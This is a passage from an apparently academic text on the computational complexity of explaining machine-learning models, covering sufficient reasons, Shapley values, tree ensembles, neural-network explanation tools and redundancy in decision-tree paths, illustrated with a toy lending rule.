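| Time at address | short 1, long 2 | 2 | 1 |

The applicant scores 12, which is 5 points more than needed. A set of answers is a sufficient reason exactly when changing all the other answers can lower the score by at most 5 points. If income is fixed, the other features can lower the score by 4 + 1 = 5 points, so income alone is sufficient. Changing income is also the minimum change that reverses the decision, because a low income would reduce the score to 6, below the 7 needed. As with a linear classifier, the method is to sort the features by how much each can change the score and start with the largest.

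This method needs only the lowest and highest value of each component. If a feature has a small, fixed number of possible values, we can find both by running the component on every possible value. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that checking a sufficient reason, finding a minimum one and finding the minimum change then all take polynomial time for any type of component.

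Trying every value is impractical if a feature can be any 32-digit binary number, since there are more than four billion of them, and impossible if it is continuous. Splines remain easy. The lowest point of a cubic piece is either at one of its ends or where its slope is zero, and one can calculate those places directly. Neural networks may be much harder even with a single input. Two ReLUs can compute

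max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Feeding the output into the same pair of units again gives two peaks, and doing this 20 times gives 524,288. A small network can therefore have a graph with far too many turning points to examine. A single number can also encode a long list of yes/no answers in its digits, so finding the network's lowest output can amount to solving a logical puzzle.

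| Possible values of each feature | Components | Check or find minimum sufficient reason | Minimum change | Completion count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Any | P | P | #P-complete |
| Many, or continuous | Splines | P | P | #P-complete |
| Many, or continuous | Neural networks or boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | #P-complete |

The last row may not apply to the boosted trees that people use. If a tree only compares its feature with cutoffs, the component is constant between neighbouring cutoffs, so trying one value from each interval quickly finds the component's minimum. The hardness that Bassan and colleagues report can arise only if the trees make more complicated tests, such as tests on individual digits of a number.

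An additive structure makes a minimum sufficient reason easier to find, even when each component is hard to analyse. Finding one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ordinary neural network. For an additive model made of neural networks, it takes only a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems. The solver finds each component's lowest and highest values, and sorting the features then gives the minimum reason without a search through sets of features. Checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for both kinds of model.

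The pattern reverses for checking whether a feature is ever decisive, which is harder with yes/no features than with continuous ones. With yes/no features, a feature with a positive weight may never change the answer if the possible totals have gaps, and checking for such gaps is coNP-complete. If the features are continuous and the curves have no jumps, the totals have no gaps. Then, as long as the model outputs yes for some inputs and no for others, a feature is never decisive only if its curve is flat, which is easy to check for splines. Bassan and colleagues did not find this sensitivity to feature type in trees, tree ensembles or neural networks.

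They conclude from their results that rounding a continuous feature into bands, which many additive modelling tools already do, can make an intractable query easy. Coarser weights can also make counting easy, provided that each feature has few values.

### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

Bassan and colleagues also study the Shapley value, the measure from game theory that SHAP uses to divide the credit for a prediction. Suppose we reveal an applicant's features one at a time in random order, and after each step compute the model's average output over the features still hidden. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in this output when we reveal it. As a formula,

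φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values. The complexity results assume that the hidden features are independent.

For the score of an additive model, the order in which features are revealed doesn't matter. In the lender's rule, if each feature is present with probability ½, feature a is expected to contribute 2 points, half its weight. Revealing that an applicant has it always raises that contribution to 4, so its Shapley value is 2. In general, the Shapley value of a component in an additive model is its value for the applicant minus its average value.

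The order does matter for the decision. Revealing a first raises the chance of approval by 5/16, from 1/2 to 13/16. If b and c are already known to be present, revealing a raises it by only 1/8, from 7/8 to 1. There are exponentially many sets S to average over, and each v(S) is a completion count expressed as a share.

If the components are splines or each feature has few values, computing Shapley values thus takes polynomial time for regression but is #P-complete for classification. The two models differ only in the final comparison with a threshold. With neural components and features that have many values, even regression is #P-complete, because averaging a single component is hard. The gap appears only for Shapley values. Applying the other queries to regression requires checking whether the output stays within some range, which brings back a threshold.

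A query that takes little computation to answer may not be the one the applicant has in mind. Marques-Silva gives an example with four yes/no features, in which the model approves only applicants who have the fourth feature and exactly two of the first three. It refuses an applicant who has all four, and having the first three is enough to guarantee the refusal. The fourth belongs to no minimal sufficient reason, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. He concludes that Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. The fourth feature's value is positive because nobody can be approved without it, so having it helps on average, but that is a poor answer to an applicant who wants to know what settled their refusal.

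### Votes among trees and linear classifiers

An ensemble collects the decisions of several models and follows the majority, sometimes giving some votes more weight. Random forests and boosted trees are the best-known examples. People generally treat them as black boxes even though they consider a single tree interpretable. The complexity results support this distinction if there is no limit on the number of trees:

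| Query | One tree | Fixed number of trees | One linear classifier | Fixed number of linear classifiers | Any number of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | P | coNP-complete from two | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | P | P | P | NP-complete from two | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete from five | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
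| Completion count | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | P | P | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

The results for two linear classifiers use the subset-sum problem in the same way as the result for a linear classifier with a linear filter. One classifier votes for approval if the total is at least T, the other if it is at most T. A loan needs both votes, so the total must be equal to T. An applicant with no features is refused, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that refusal exactly when no selection of the weights adds up to T.

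For the minimum sufficient reason query, Bassan and colleagues reduce from a harder version of subset-sum. One player picks numbers from one list, then an opponent picks from another, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can keep the total from equaling a target whatever the opponent picks. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and five linear classifiers are enough to encode it. The query is already coNP-hard with two, because asking whether there is a reason of size zero means checking whether the empty set is sufficient.

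These hardness results, like others for linear classifiers, depend on large weights. If two classifiers have small whole-number weights, an algorithm can tabulate every pair of totals they can reach. With totals up to 5,000 each, the table has about 25 million entries, which a computer can handle. Checking sufficient reasons, finding minimum changes and counting completions therefore take polynomial time for any fixed number of classifiers with small weights, although the table grows exponentially with the number of classifiers.

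The queries are easier when the number of trees is fixed, because the trees can be merged into one. Ordyniak and colleagues attach copies of one tree to the leaves of another and repeat this until all the trees are included. Each final leaf corresponds to one vote from every tree and is labelled with the majority decision. If each of k trees has at most m leaves, the merged tree has at most mᵏ. Four of the five queries take polynomial time on a single tree, so they also take polynomial time on k trees for any fixed k. The minimum sufficient reason query is NP-complete even for one tree, and remains so for k trees.

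The exponent makes this useful only for small ensembles. Three trees with 100 leaves each merge into a tree with at most a million leaves. For 100 trees with three leaves each, which also have 300 leaves in total, the bound is 3¹⁰⁰, more than 10⁴⁷. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who care about explanation to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This advice conflicts with the idea that an ensemble becomes more interpretable as its parts get smaller. Bassan and colleagues also show that all five queries remain intractable when every part has a constant size but the number of parts is unlimited.

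Trees that make at most two tests each are enough for this. The example is again the search for k people who all know one another in a crowd of n. For each pair of people who don't know each other, Ordyniak and colleagues add n copies of a tree that votes against any group containing both. For each person, they add a tree that votes for any group containing that person, and they add enough constant "no" votes to set the threshold. A group that includes two strangers loses n votes, and adding more members can't make up for that. The ensemble therefore accepts a group exactly when it has at least k members and they all know one another, so deciding whether there is a group it accepts is NP-complete.

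If each tree made only one test, the difficulty would disappear. Every vote would then depend on a single feature, so the ensemble would be an additive model. With yes/no features and equal votes, it would be a linear classifier with small weights, and all four of the original queries could be answered in polynomial time, even with a thousand trees.

The interaction between their parts therefore makes questions about these models computationally hard to answer. A neural network used as a component doesn't add to this difficulty if its only input is one feature with a few possible values, because its effect on the total doesn't depend on the other components. Large numbers of two-test trees do add to it, because the same answer to a test may win one tree's vote and lose another's. A single tree with many leaves avoids this problem because each applicant reaches only one leaf.

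This explains why the definition ranks rule sets so low, but it doesn't fully justify the ranking. Someone with fifty short rules can see what each rule does and still be unable to tell whether the rules together leave anyone out, so the complexity result describes a real limit on what they understand. But an approved applicant who only wants to know why can point to the rule they met. C-interpretability doesn't reflect how easy that is, because it grades a family of models by the hardest instances of each query.

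## Objections to the definition: model size, worst cases and contrived classes

The definition measures time against the length of the written model, so a family can do well because its models are long. Suppose a lender records n yes/no features, where n is odd, and approves anyone who has more than half of them. A linear classifier for this rule needs n weights of 1 and a threshold of (n + 1)/2. A decision tree needs at least C(n, (n + 1)/2) approving leaves, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m features out of n. With 21 features, that is at least 352,716 leaves.

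To see why, let m = (n + 1)/2 and consider an applicant who has exactly m features. The rule approves this applicant but would refuse them if they lost any one feature. Their path through the tree must therefore test all m features. If it skipped one, an otherwise identical applicant without that feature would reach the same leaf and get the loan. The "yes" answers along the path are exactly the applicant's m features, so applicants with different sets of m features reach different leaves. There are C(n, m) such sets.

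The same argument applies to refusals, so with 21 features the tree has at least 705,432 leaves and 1.4 million edges. Only about 2.1 million different applicants are possible. An algorithm that makes one pass over the tree does nearly as much work as one that tries every applicant, yet it counts as fast because the tree is so large.

The example is a weaker objection for decision diagrams, for which Barceló and colleagues proved their tractability results. A diagram can merge all paths with the same number of "yes" and "no" answers so far, so it needs only 121 tests. But switching to diagrams doesn't always meet the objection. A fast procedure for turning every linear classifier into a diagram probably doesn't exist, because it would let a computer count completions quickly, and that problem is #P-complete for linear classifiers.

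### What compact models cost to query

Darwiche and Marquis treated compactness as a separate scale because the forms that make queries easy tend to be long. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, show how large the difference in length can be for trained models. They turned random forests of 15 to 100 trees into logical circuits, which can count votes compactly by sorting them. Each sorting step takes two votes and moves any "yes" to the front, using an "or" to compute the first place and an "and" to compute the second. After the votes of eight trees are sorted, the fourth place is "yes" exactly when at least four trees voted yes.

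One forest of 25 trees, trained on thyroid data, had 527 nodes. Its circuit had 3,529 nodes. A decision diagram built by an earlier method had 210,832 nodes and took over 200 times as long to produce as the circuit. This growth isn't inevitable, since another forest, with 100 trees and 2,904 nodes, was equivalent to a diagram of only 15 nodes.

To compute explanations quickly, Ji and Darwiche need more than the compact circuits. They build a special kind of diagram that tracks which values each feature can still take along a path. A computer can then derive a formula that summarises all the reasons for a decision, in time proportional to the diagram's size. However, they have no useful bound on how long it takes to build the diagram.

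### Holding size, function or accuracy fixed

C-interpretability comes closest to comparing models of equal length, because it measures computing time relative to model length. This favours trees, because a short tree can't express many of the functions that a short network can. For example, a lender who wants to approve loans by majority vote over 21 features can't use a short tree.

One could instead compare models that make the same decisions. For the majority rule, sorting the weights finds the minimum change and the minimum sufficient reason. Because the weights are small, a table with a few hundred entries gives any completion count. The linear classifier therefore needs far less computation than the tree for all four queries, including completion counts, where the definition ranks trees higher.

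Fixing the function doesn't help networks in the same way. A network that encodes a logical formula with no solution rejects every input, so the equivalent tree is a single leaf. Yet deciding whether a network is equivalent to that leaf is coNP-complete. Networks can therefore be hard to explain even when they compute a trivial function, not only when they pack a large tree into a small space.

A lender choosing a model would probably want to train each family on the same data until the models predict equally well, and then measure how much computation their explanations take. The result would depend on the data, so a theorem about whole families can't determine it. If a tree of 50 leaves matches the network's accuracy, the majority example doesn't matter to the choice. But if matching the network takes a tree of 500,000 leaves, explanations may be too slow to compute even when the time required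 is polynomial in the size of the tree.

### Exact explanation of trained tree ensembles

Hardness proofs use models built to encode a hard problem, and training may rarely produce such models. Marques-Silva cites the precedent of the simplex algorithm for linear optimisation, which takes exponential time in the worst case but rarely in practice. Solvers for satisfiability and related problems have also improved greatly over the past two decades.

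To check a sufficient reason for a random forest, a program can write the trees as logical conditions, with a helper variable for each tree's vote. Without these variables, Ji and Darwiche note, a majority vote takes exponential length to write in conjunctive normal form. The program then fixes the answers in the proposed reason, adds the condition that the forest gives the opposite decision, and uses a SAT solver to search for an applicant who meets all the conditions. If there is none, the reason is sufficient. For boosted trees, which add up scores, a program can use a MaxSAT solver to find the assignment that gives the opposing class the largest lead.

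According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of such methods, both approaches compute explanations efficiently. Finding a reason with the fewest features takes more than dropping features one at a time, and the lender's original rule can illustrate the search. Take the applicant with all five features:

1. With nothing fixed, the solver finds that losing a and b leads to a refusal. Every sufficient reason must therefore include a or b.
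2. The program tries a alone. The solver finds that losing b, c and d leads to a refusal, so the reason must also include one of those three.
3. The program tries b alone, which meets both conditions, but losing a and c leads to a refusal.
4. No single feature is in all three sets, so the program tries a and b together. The solver finds no refusal, which proves that this reason has the fewest possible features.

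For the lender's rule, sorting the weights gives the same answer at once. For a forest, the search may need many rounds, and each round requires finding the smallest candidate and checking it, which are both hard problems. Listing every explanation is harder still. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026), which uses a related kind of logical solver, reports averages for random forests only over the cases where the listing finished.

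### Where the tools stop on neural networks

Marques-Silva reported in 2024 that solvers could explain tree ensembles efficiently, but that medium-sized and large neural networks had remained a challenge since 2019. Tools have since improved. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) timed explanations of four image classifiers on an Apple M2 Pro machine, comparing an exact tool, VeriX+, with its own method followed by VeriX+. Both produce reasons from which no pixel can be dropped. The figures are averages over images whose classification a permitted change could alter.

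| Network | VeriX+ alone: pixels in the reason | Seconds | With FAME first: pixels in the reason | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 224 | 13.7 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 114 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 138.1 |

The guarantee is weaker than the one in the original definition of a sufficient reason, which lets the unfixed pixels take any value. Here each unfixed pixel may change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs, where 1 would usually be the whole range from black to white. The results therefore show that a computer can explain what these networks do very close to a given image, but not that it can answer the query that Barceló and colleagues proved hard.

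FAME gets much of its speed by treating the network as if it were linear. It computes linear bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every permitted change, then uses them to calculate the most that each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead. If these reductions add up to no more than the lead for a group of pixels, the method can leave the whole group unfixed. With two classes, sorting the pixels by their reductions finds the largest such group, just as sorting the features explains a linear classifier. With more classes the problem is NP-hard, so Boumazouza and colleagues use a greedy method.

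The bounds may be too loose to show that a pixel is irrelevant, so the first result may be longer than necessary. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, the bounds produced a reason of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds. Using the exact tool to check whether any more pixels could be dropped raised the total time to 138 seconds but didn't shorten the reason on average.

On ResNet-2B, a deeper network trained on small colour photographs, Boumazouza and colleagues report that exact methods are intractable and only the approximate reasons are available. Even for small networks, the computation can exceed a time limit. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) resized images of digits from 10 × 10 up to 50 × 50 pixels, and used a network with only two hidden layers of 50 units to reduce time-outs. VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, makes one verification query per pixel, so larger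 images need many more queries. Its running time grew only moderately with the number of layers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) cut the time for provably sufficient reasons by 36% to 56% on three sets of images by working with simplified versions of the networks. That reduction is useful, but if the time grows exponentially with the size of the network, a modest increase in size would cancel it.

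The worst-case objection is therefore strong against some of the rankings. The definition ranks tree ensembles and neural networks equally on all four queries, even though solvers work well on many trained ensembles and poorly on networks of modest size. A tractability result is more dependable because it holds for every model in the family, including any that training might produce.

The difference between NP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy also affects how many SAT solver calls an explanation may require. Bassan and colleagues point out that if the number of trees in an ensemble is fixed, a SAT solver can find a minimum sufficient reason without an exponential number of calls. For an ensemble of five or more linear classifiers, the number of calls may be exponential in the worst case.

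### One model at a time

A lender has to explain the particular model it uses, not a whole family of models. If that model is a network with 20 binary features, NP-hardness is no obstacle, because a computer can run the network on all 1,048,576 possible applicants. A network that classifies digit images of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, and even if each pixel were only black or white, no computer could run it on all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. The growth that the theory describes therefore matters in practice for the image network but not for the lender's.

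Parameters such as the number of trees in a forest and the number of leaves per tree bring the theory closer to individual models because one can measure them. If the number of leaves per tree is constant, four of the five queries that Bassan and colleagues study are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of trees. If the number of leaves can grow, checking a sufficient reason is coW[1]-complete, so theorists expect the exponent in the running time to keep rising with the number of trees.

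These results still describe the worst model with given parameter values, and the bounds can be enormous. Ordyniak and colleagues use the same circuit method for forests as for rule sets. The parameter combines the number of trees with the number of leaves in each tree that give the rarer answer, approve or refuse. For ten trees with five such leaves each, the bound on the circuit's complexity is more than three quadrillion, though a SAT solver may easily handle a real forest of that size.

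Barceló and colleagues list their reliance on worst cases as a limitation and call for parameters that better reflect how hard a family of models is to interpret in practice. Such a parameter would have to explain why solvers succeed on forests of trained trees when other forests with the same numbers of trees and leaves are intractable. Counting trees, leaves or layers doesn't capture how the parts of a trained model relate to one another.

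### Padded networks and tables of answers

Barceló and colleagues define a class of models as any way of grouping models together, which allows contrived classes. For example, we could add 2ⁿ units whose weights are all zero to every neural network with n features. The decisions stay the same, but the written model becomes exponentially longer because each zero counts as a digit. Trying all 2ⁿ applicants then takes polynomial time in the model's length. So does finding a minimum sufficient reason, since there are 2ⁿ sets of features to try and at most 2ⁿ completions to check for each.

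All four queries are therefore tractable for padded networks. If the usual assumptions about complexity classes hold, the definition ranks padded networks above ordinary networks on every query, above decision trees on minimum sufficient reasons and above linear classifiers on completion counts, even though padding a network with zeros does not make it easier to understand.

A second imaginary family consists of networks that each come with a full table of their decisions. These networks get the same ranking, for the same reason. Someone could look up an applicant in the table, but the information in it doesn't count towards the ranking, because a million zeros would improve the ranking just as much.

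One could restrict the definition to natural families, meaning the kinds of model that people train. This fits the popular claim, which isn't about padded networks. But nobody has defined "natural", and the restriction doesn't settle which family to use for a given model. A lender's network with 20 features belongs both to the family of all ReLU networks, for which the queries are hard, and to the family of ReLU networks with at most 20 features, for which they are easy. Both families seem natural. If people count only the families that seem interpretable, they can no longer use the definition to test their intuitions.

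A more principled repair is to require that a model's length be at most some fixed polynomial in its number of features. This excludes the padded networks, the tables and the enormous trees for majority votes. The hardness results still hold, because one can add features that a model ignores until its length is within the bound. The extra features don't affect minimum changes or minimum sufficient reasons, and each one doubles the completion count.

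The repair has a loophole, since someone could also pad an easy family with features that its models ignore. For example, a network might receive a million features and use only 20. This is less troubling, because a model that visibly uses only 20 features is easier to explain than one that uses them all. Removing useless parts before measuring a model wouldn't work in general. Weights of zero are easy to find, but a unit with nonzero weights may also never affect a decision, and checking whether it does can require solving the puzzle that the network encodes.

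### Ties and large exponents

Under the definition, forests of exactly ten trees are as interpretable as single trees when the task is checking a sufficient reason, even though merging ten trees of 50 leaves each may produce a tree with nearly 10¹⁷ leaves. A lender can therefore learn very little from this ranking about whether it will ever get an explanation.

Ties among the hard families can be just as uninformative. Bassan and colleagues prove that no explanation query makes single neural networks strictly more c-interpretable than ensembles of networks, because one can quickly join an ensemble's networks into a single larger network that takes the vote. Any query about the ensemble then becomes a query about one network. By this standard, an ensemble of 100 networks is as interpretable as one of its members, though people who have to work out why the ensemble refused a loan might well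 find a single member easier to interpret.

An advantage of the coarse classes is that membership in P hardly depends on the kind of computer or on small changes in how one writes the model, whereas the difference between n² and n³ steps may depend on both. The proof that the ranking can't be circular also relies on reductions, which may themselves take n³ steps. To separate n² from n¹⁰, one would need much more limited reductions and would have to prove the results again for them.

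## Whether people can read an explanation off a simple model

The complexity results measure how much work a computer must do to answer a question about a model. People who call a model interpretable may instead mean that a person can work out its output by hand in a reasonable time, which is called simulatability, or that a person understands why it gives the outputs it does. A model can be easy for a computer to answer questions about without having either of these properties, and it can have either one without the other two.

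A computer can easily explain the diabetes classifier with a million features by sorting the weights, but no doctor could work through them or keep them all in mind.

A neural network of a hundred "not" and "and" units can encode a logical puzzle. Someone could work out its output for one input by hand in an afternoon, but they would still have no idea why the network gave that output. No known algorithm explains all such networks efficiently.

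A model might accept a conference timetable only if it meets ten thousand scheduling constraints. The organisers understand a rejection, such as one caused by a speaker having two sessions at once. But they would never check all the constraints by hand, and finding the fewest changes that would make a rejected timetable acceptable is NP-hard.

The literature doesn't always distinguish these properties. Räz uses Lipton's term "simulatability" for the fact that a linear model's output can be computed efficiently. But a computer can also compute a neural network's output efficiently, so the term separates simple models from networks only if a person has to do the computing.

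### Unnecessary tests on a tree's paths

The usual explanation of a decision tree's prediction is the path that led to it. An applicant who has only features a and c follows the path "a yes, b no, c yes" through the lender's tree and gets the loan. But a and c are worth 6 points by themselves, so the answer to b makes no difference. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if some of its answers are unnecessary for guaranteeing the prediction. Most of the lender's paths are redundant:

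| Path | Decision | Answers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| a yes, b yes | approve | both |
| a yes, b no, c yes | approve | a, c |
| a yes, b no, c no, d yes, e yes | approve | a, d, e |
| a yes, b no, c no, d yes, e no | refuse | b, c, e |
| a yes, b no, c no, d no | refuse | b, c, d |
| a no, b yes, c yes, d yes | approve | b, c, d |
| a no, b yes, c yes, d no, e yes | approve | b, c, e |
| a no, b yes, c yes, d no, e no | refuse | a, d, e |
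| a no, b yes, c no | refuse | a, c |
| a no, b no | refuse | both |

Eight of the ten paths are redundant, and half of all possible applicants follow one of those eight. On average, about 35% of the tests on a redundant path are unnecessary.

The unnecessary answers on approving paths are always "no", and those on refusing paths are always "yes", because every feature in the lender's rule can only help an applicant, so lacking one never helps guarantee an approval. The same holds for any rule on yes/no features in which no feature counts against anyone. Under such a rule, any approving path that contains a "no" is redundant, and so is any refusing path that contains a "yes". A tree has only one path on which every answer is "yes" and one on which every answer is "no", so at most two of its paths can be free of redundancy, however the lender arranges the tests.

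Some trees have no redundancy. In the four-leaf tree that approves applicants with exactly one of a and b, both answers matter on every path. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a tree is free of redundancy exactly when none of its paths, read as rules, can lose a condition without becoming false. They argue that trees learned from data are very unlikely to be free of redundancy. In many ordinary lending rules, good features help and never harm, and any tree with more than two leaves that follows such a rule has some redundancy.

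The number of unnecessary tests can also grow without limit. The 2020 proof uses n features grouped in pairs, and a rule that approves anyone who has both features of at least one pair. Suppose an applicant has the first feature of every pair but the second feature of only the last pair. A tree that tests the pairs in order tests all n features for this applicant, although the last two are enough to guarantee approval.

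That proof covers only one tree for the rule, so a better tree might have avoided the problem. The 2022 proof covers every accurate tree for a simpler rule, which approves anyone who has at least one of m features. Whichever feature a tree tests first, applicants who have it are approved, and those who lack it face the same rule with the remaining m − 1 features. The tree must therefore be a single chain of m tests. An applicant who has only the last feature goes through all m tests, so the path is m times as long as the shortest reason for approval, which is that one feature. Reordering the tests only changes which applicant has the long path.

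The example is also extreme in that, with 20 features, only one of about a million possible applicants reaches the last "yes", and half stop after the first test. Someone who sees the whole tree will notice at once that every "yes" leads to approval. The proof therefore shows that a path can be a very long explanation, but not that people couldn't find a shorter one.

### Redundancy in published and trained trees

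Izza and colleagues found redundant paths in 24 example trees from textbooks and other publications. The share of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. The tree in the first figure of the 1984 book on CART, a method for learning trees, has four paths, two of which are redundant. A larger tree from a medical paper has 20 paths, 13 of which are redundant. Those 13 cover 63% of all possible inputs. Izza and colleagues warn that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis.

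They describe their list of publications as non-exhaustive, so it doesn't establish how common redundancy is in published trees generally. Eight of the 24 trees are also very small, with only three paths, one of them redundant. One textbook tree, for example, predicts "cross" if y is above 0.73, and otherwise predicts "cross" if x is above 0.64. For a point with a low y and a high x, the test of y is unnecessary, but a reader can see this from the picture.

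Trees that a computer learns from data are a better test. For the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on 80 public datasets. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to six tests per path. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) had no such limit and often produced much deeper trees. The table gives the results for six datasets, along with their reported averages. "Coverage" is the share of all possible inputs that follow a redundant path.

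| Dataset | IAI: paths | Redundant | Coverage | ITI: paths | Redundant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 22 | 86% | 89% | 29 | 65% | 41% |
| lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 254 | 69% | 80% |
| adult | 42 | 33% | 25% | 255 | 75% | 91% |
| spambase | 32 | 37% | 12% | 72 | 76% | 98% |
| compas | 39 | 17% | 8% | 92 | 66% | 43% |
| letter | 64 | 1% | 0% | 2,429 | 6% | 7% |
| Average | | 32.1% | 20.1% | | 46.9% | 37.7% |

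Izza and colleagues conclude that these trees cannot give users a short explanation for the "vast majority" of cases. That is true of some trees, such as the one ITI learned from the spambase data, but the averages don't support it as a general claim. Coverage also counts every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that never occur, so it doesn't measure how many real people would get a redundant explanation.

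The amount of redundancy also matters. On the redundant paths of IAI's lending tree, an average of 25% of the features are unnecessary. No path has more than six tests, so this usually means one extra condition, or at most two. Few readers would find an explanation unintelligible because it has five conditions when four would have been enough.

Izza and colleagues show that paths in deeper trees can be much longer. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data has 40 tests, although five or six features are enough to determine the prediction. In another tree, with nearly 10,000 nodes, nine features are enough for a path of 48 tests. The gap is partly due to paths that test the same feature more than once. The adult dataset has only 12 features, but the listed paths in its tree contain up to 16 tests. Even so, a person given 40 conditions would have trouble finding the five or six features that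 matter.

Making trees as small as possible doesn't remove the redundancy. Xiyang Hu, Cynthia Rudin and Margo Seltzer developed a method called OSDT, which looks for the best trade-off between a tree's accuracy and its size. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from OSDT and a successor, and found that between 55% and 75% of their paths were redundant. In a tree for tic-tac-toe, one path tests five features, although two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. An optimal tree has no unnecessary leaves, but a test it needs to separate some cases may be irrelevant to others.

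### Whether a redundant path is a bad explanation

A computer can remove the unnecessary answers quickly. It compares the applicant's path with every path that leads to the opposite decision. For the applicant who has only a and c, there are five refusing paths:

| Refusing path | Answers of the applicant that rule it out |
|---|---|
| a yes, b no, c no, d yes, e no | c |
| a yes, b no, c no, d no | c |
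| a no, b yes, c yes, d no, e no | a, b |
| a no, b yes, c no | a, b, c |
| a no, b no | a |

A set of answers guarantees approval exactly when it rules out all five refusing paths. Without b, the answers to a and c still rule out all five. Without a, the last path becomes possible, and without c, the first two become possible. The computer therefore drops b and keeps the others. In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the tree's size. Finding a reason with the fewest possible features is NP-complete for trees, but this procedure only has to find one from which no answer can be dropped.

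Removing the redundancy takes little time in practice. IAI took an average of 70 seconds to train a tree, and Izza and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from it. ITI trained its trees in about a tenth of a second, but removing their redundancy took longer, 0.29 seconds, because they were deeper.

A similar comparison shows an applicant what to change. Suppose an applicant who has only a and d is refused. The first three approving paths in the lender's tree each differ from the applicant's answers in one place (b, c and e respectively). The other two require more changes, including at least one of these. So the applicant can get the loan by adding any one of b, c and e. Izza and colleagues prove that each minimal set of changes corresponds to a path that leads to the other decision. There are thus never more such sets than paths, whereas the number of minimal sufficient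 reasons can grow exponentially. For a small tree, a person could do this comparison by eye. It is therefore easier to read off a tree what would have to change than which answers were enough for the decision.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees need explaining and should not serve as the explanations. In their view, trees can justifiably be called interpretable because a computer can efficiently find rigorous explanations of their predictions. This view is very close to the idea behind c-interpretability. Accepting it means giving up the usual reason for preferring trees, which is that people can understand them without such a computation.

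Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, extend the argument to rule lists, whose reasons are hard to compute in theory but usually easy to find in practice. They still recommend such models in some settings, because solvers can explain them efficiently. But they say that people who inspect a tree usually can't find an explanation less redundant than the path. Marques-Silva goes further and lists the intrinsic interpretability of these models as the first of three "myths" about explainable AI.

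Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are not interpretable as long as interpretability means succinctness, that is, short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary. Someone who rejects this definition can accept all their theorems and still consider trees interpretable. Counting unnecessary tests also doesn't settle the claim about what people can find by inspection, because that claim is about human ability.

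One reply is that a redundant path is still correct. Everyone who gives the answers on the path gets the same decision, so the path is a sufficient reason, although longer than necessary. Many popular explanation methods lack this guarantee. Marques-Silva reports that methods that don't use a model's internal workings usually list features that are not sufficient for the prediction, so an applicant could match every feature listed for an approval and still be refused.

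A correct path can still mislead. Suppose an applicant who has only b and d is refused and given the path "a no, b yes, c no". The applicant might think that having b counted against them, when it raised their score by 3 points. The answers to a and c were enough for the refusal, so b can be left out of the explanation. Preventing this misunderstanding seems a better reason to leave it out than making the explanation slightly shorter.

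The unnecessary tests are a defect only when a path has to explain why one applicant got a particular decision. The tree needs them to divide all applicants into separate groups. Without them, the approving paths become the five overlapping rules of the lender's rule set, and adding up the applicants each path covers no longer gives the total number of approvals.

A path can also leave out reasons. An applicant with all five features gets the loan through the path "a yes, b yes". Neither feature on that path is redundant, but b, c and e together would also have guaranteed approval, and c and e aren't on the path. Izza and colleagues chose to study reasons within the path because these apply to everyone who follows it. An applicant worried about losing feature a would learn more from the second reason, which doesn't depend on a.

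### How well people can do the calculation

Experiments can test whether people can use simple models. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a study in which participants recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific worked with decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks on several datasets. The study tested whether participants could work out a model's output for a given input (simulatability) and how the output changes when the input does ("what if" explainability). It measured their accuracy and response time.

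The results matched the popular ranking. Participants could use trees and logistic regressions for these tasks and did better with them than with neural networks. The more operations a model performed, the longer participants took and the less accurate they were on the two tasks combined.

A rough count for the lender's policy shows why the number of operations might produce this ranking. If each multiplication, addition and comparison counts as one operation, the linear classifier needs ten for every applicant. The tree needs at most five, and about three on average if all applicants are equally likely. A neural network with one hidden layer of three units needs about 40, even if it makes the same decisions.

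If a model is hard to use because of the operations it requires, its family matters only indirectly. A tiny network could then be easier to work through than a logistic regression with hundreds of features, as Lipton argued. The study limits its comparison to the datasets, inputs and model displays it used. Its finding that networks are harder could change with the size of the networks or how a table or diagram presents them.

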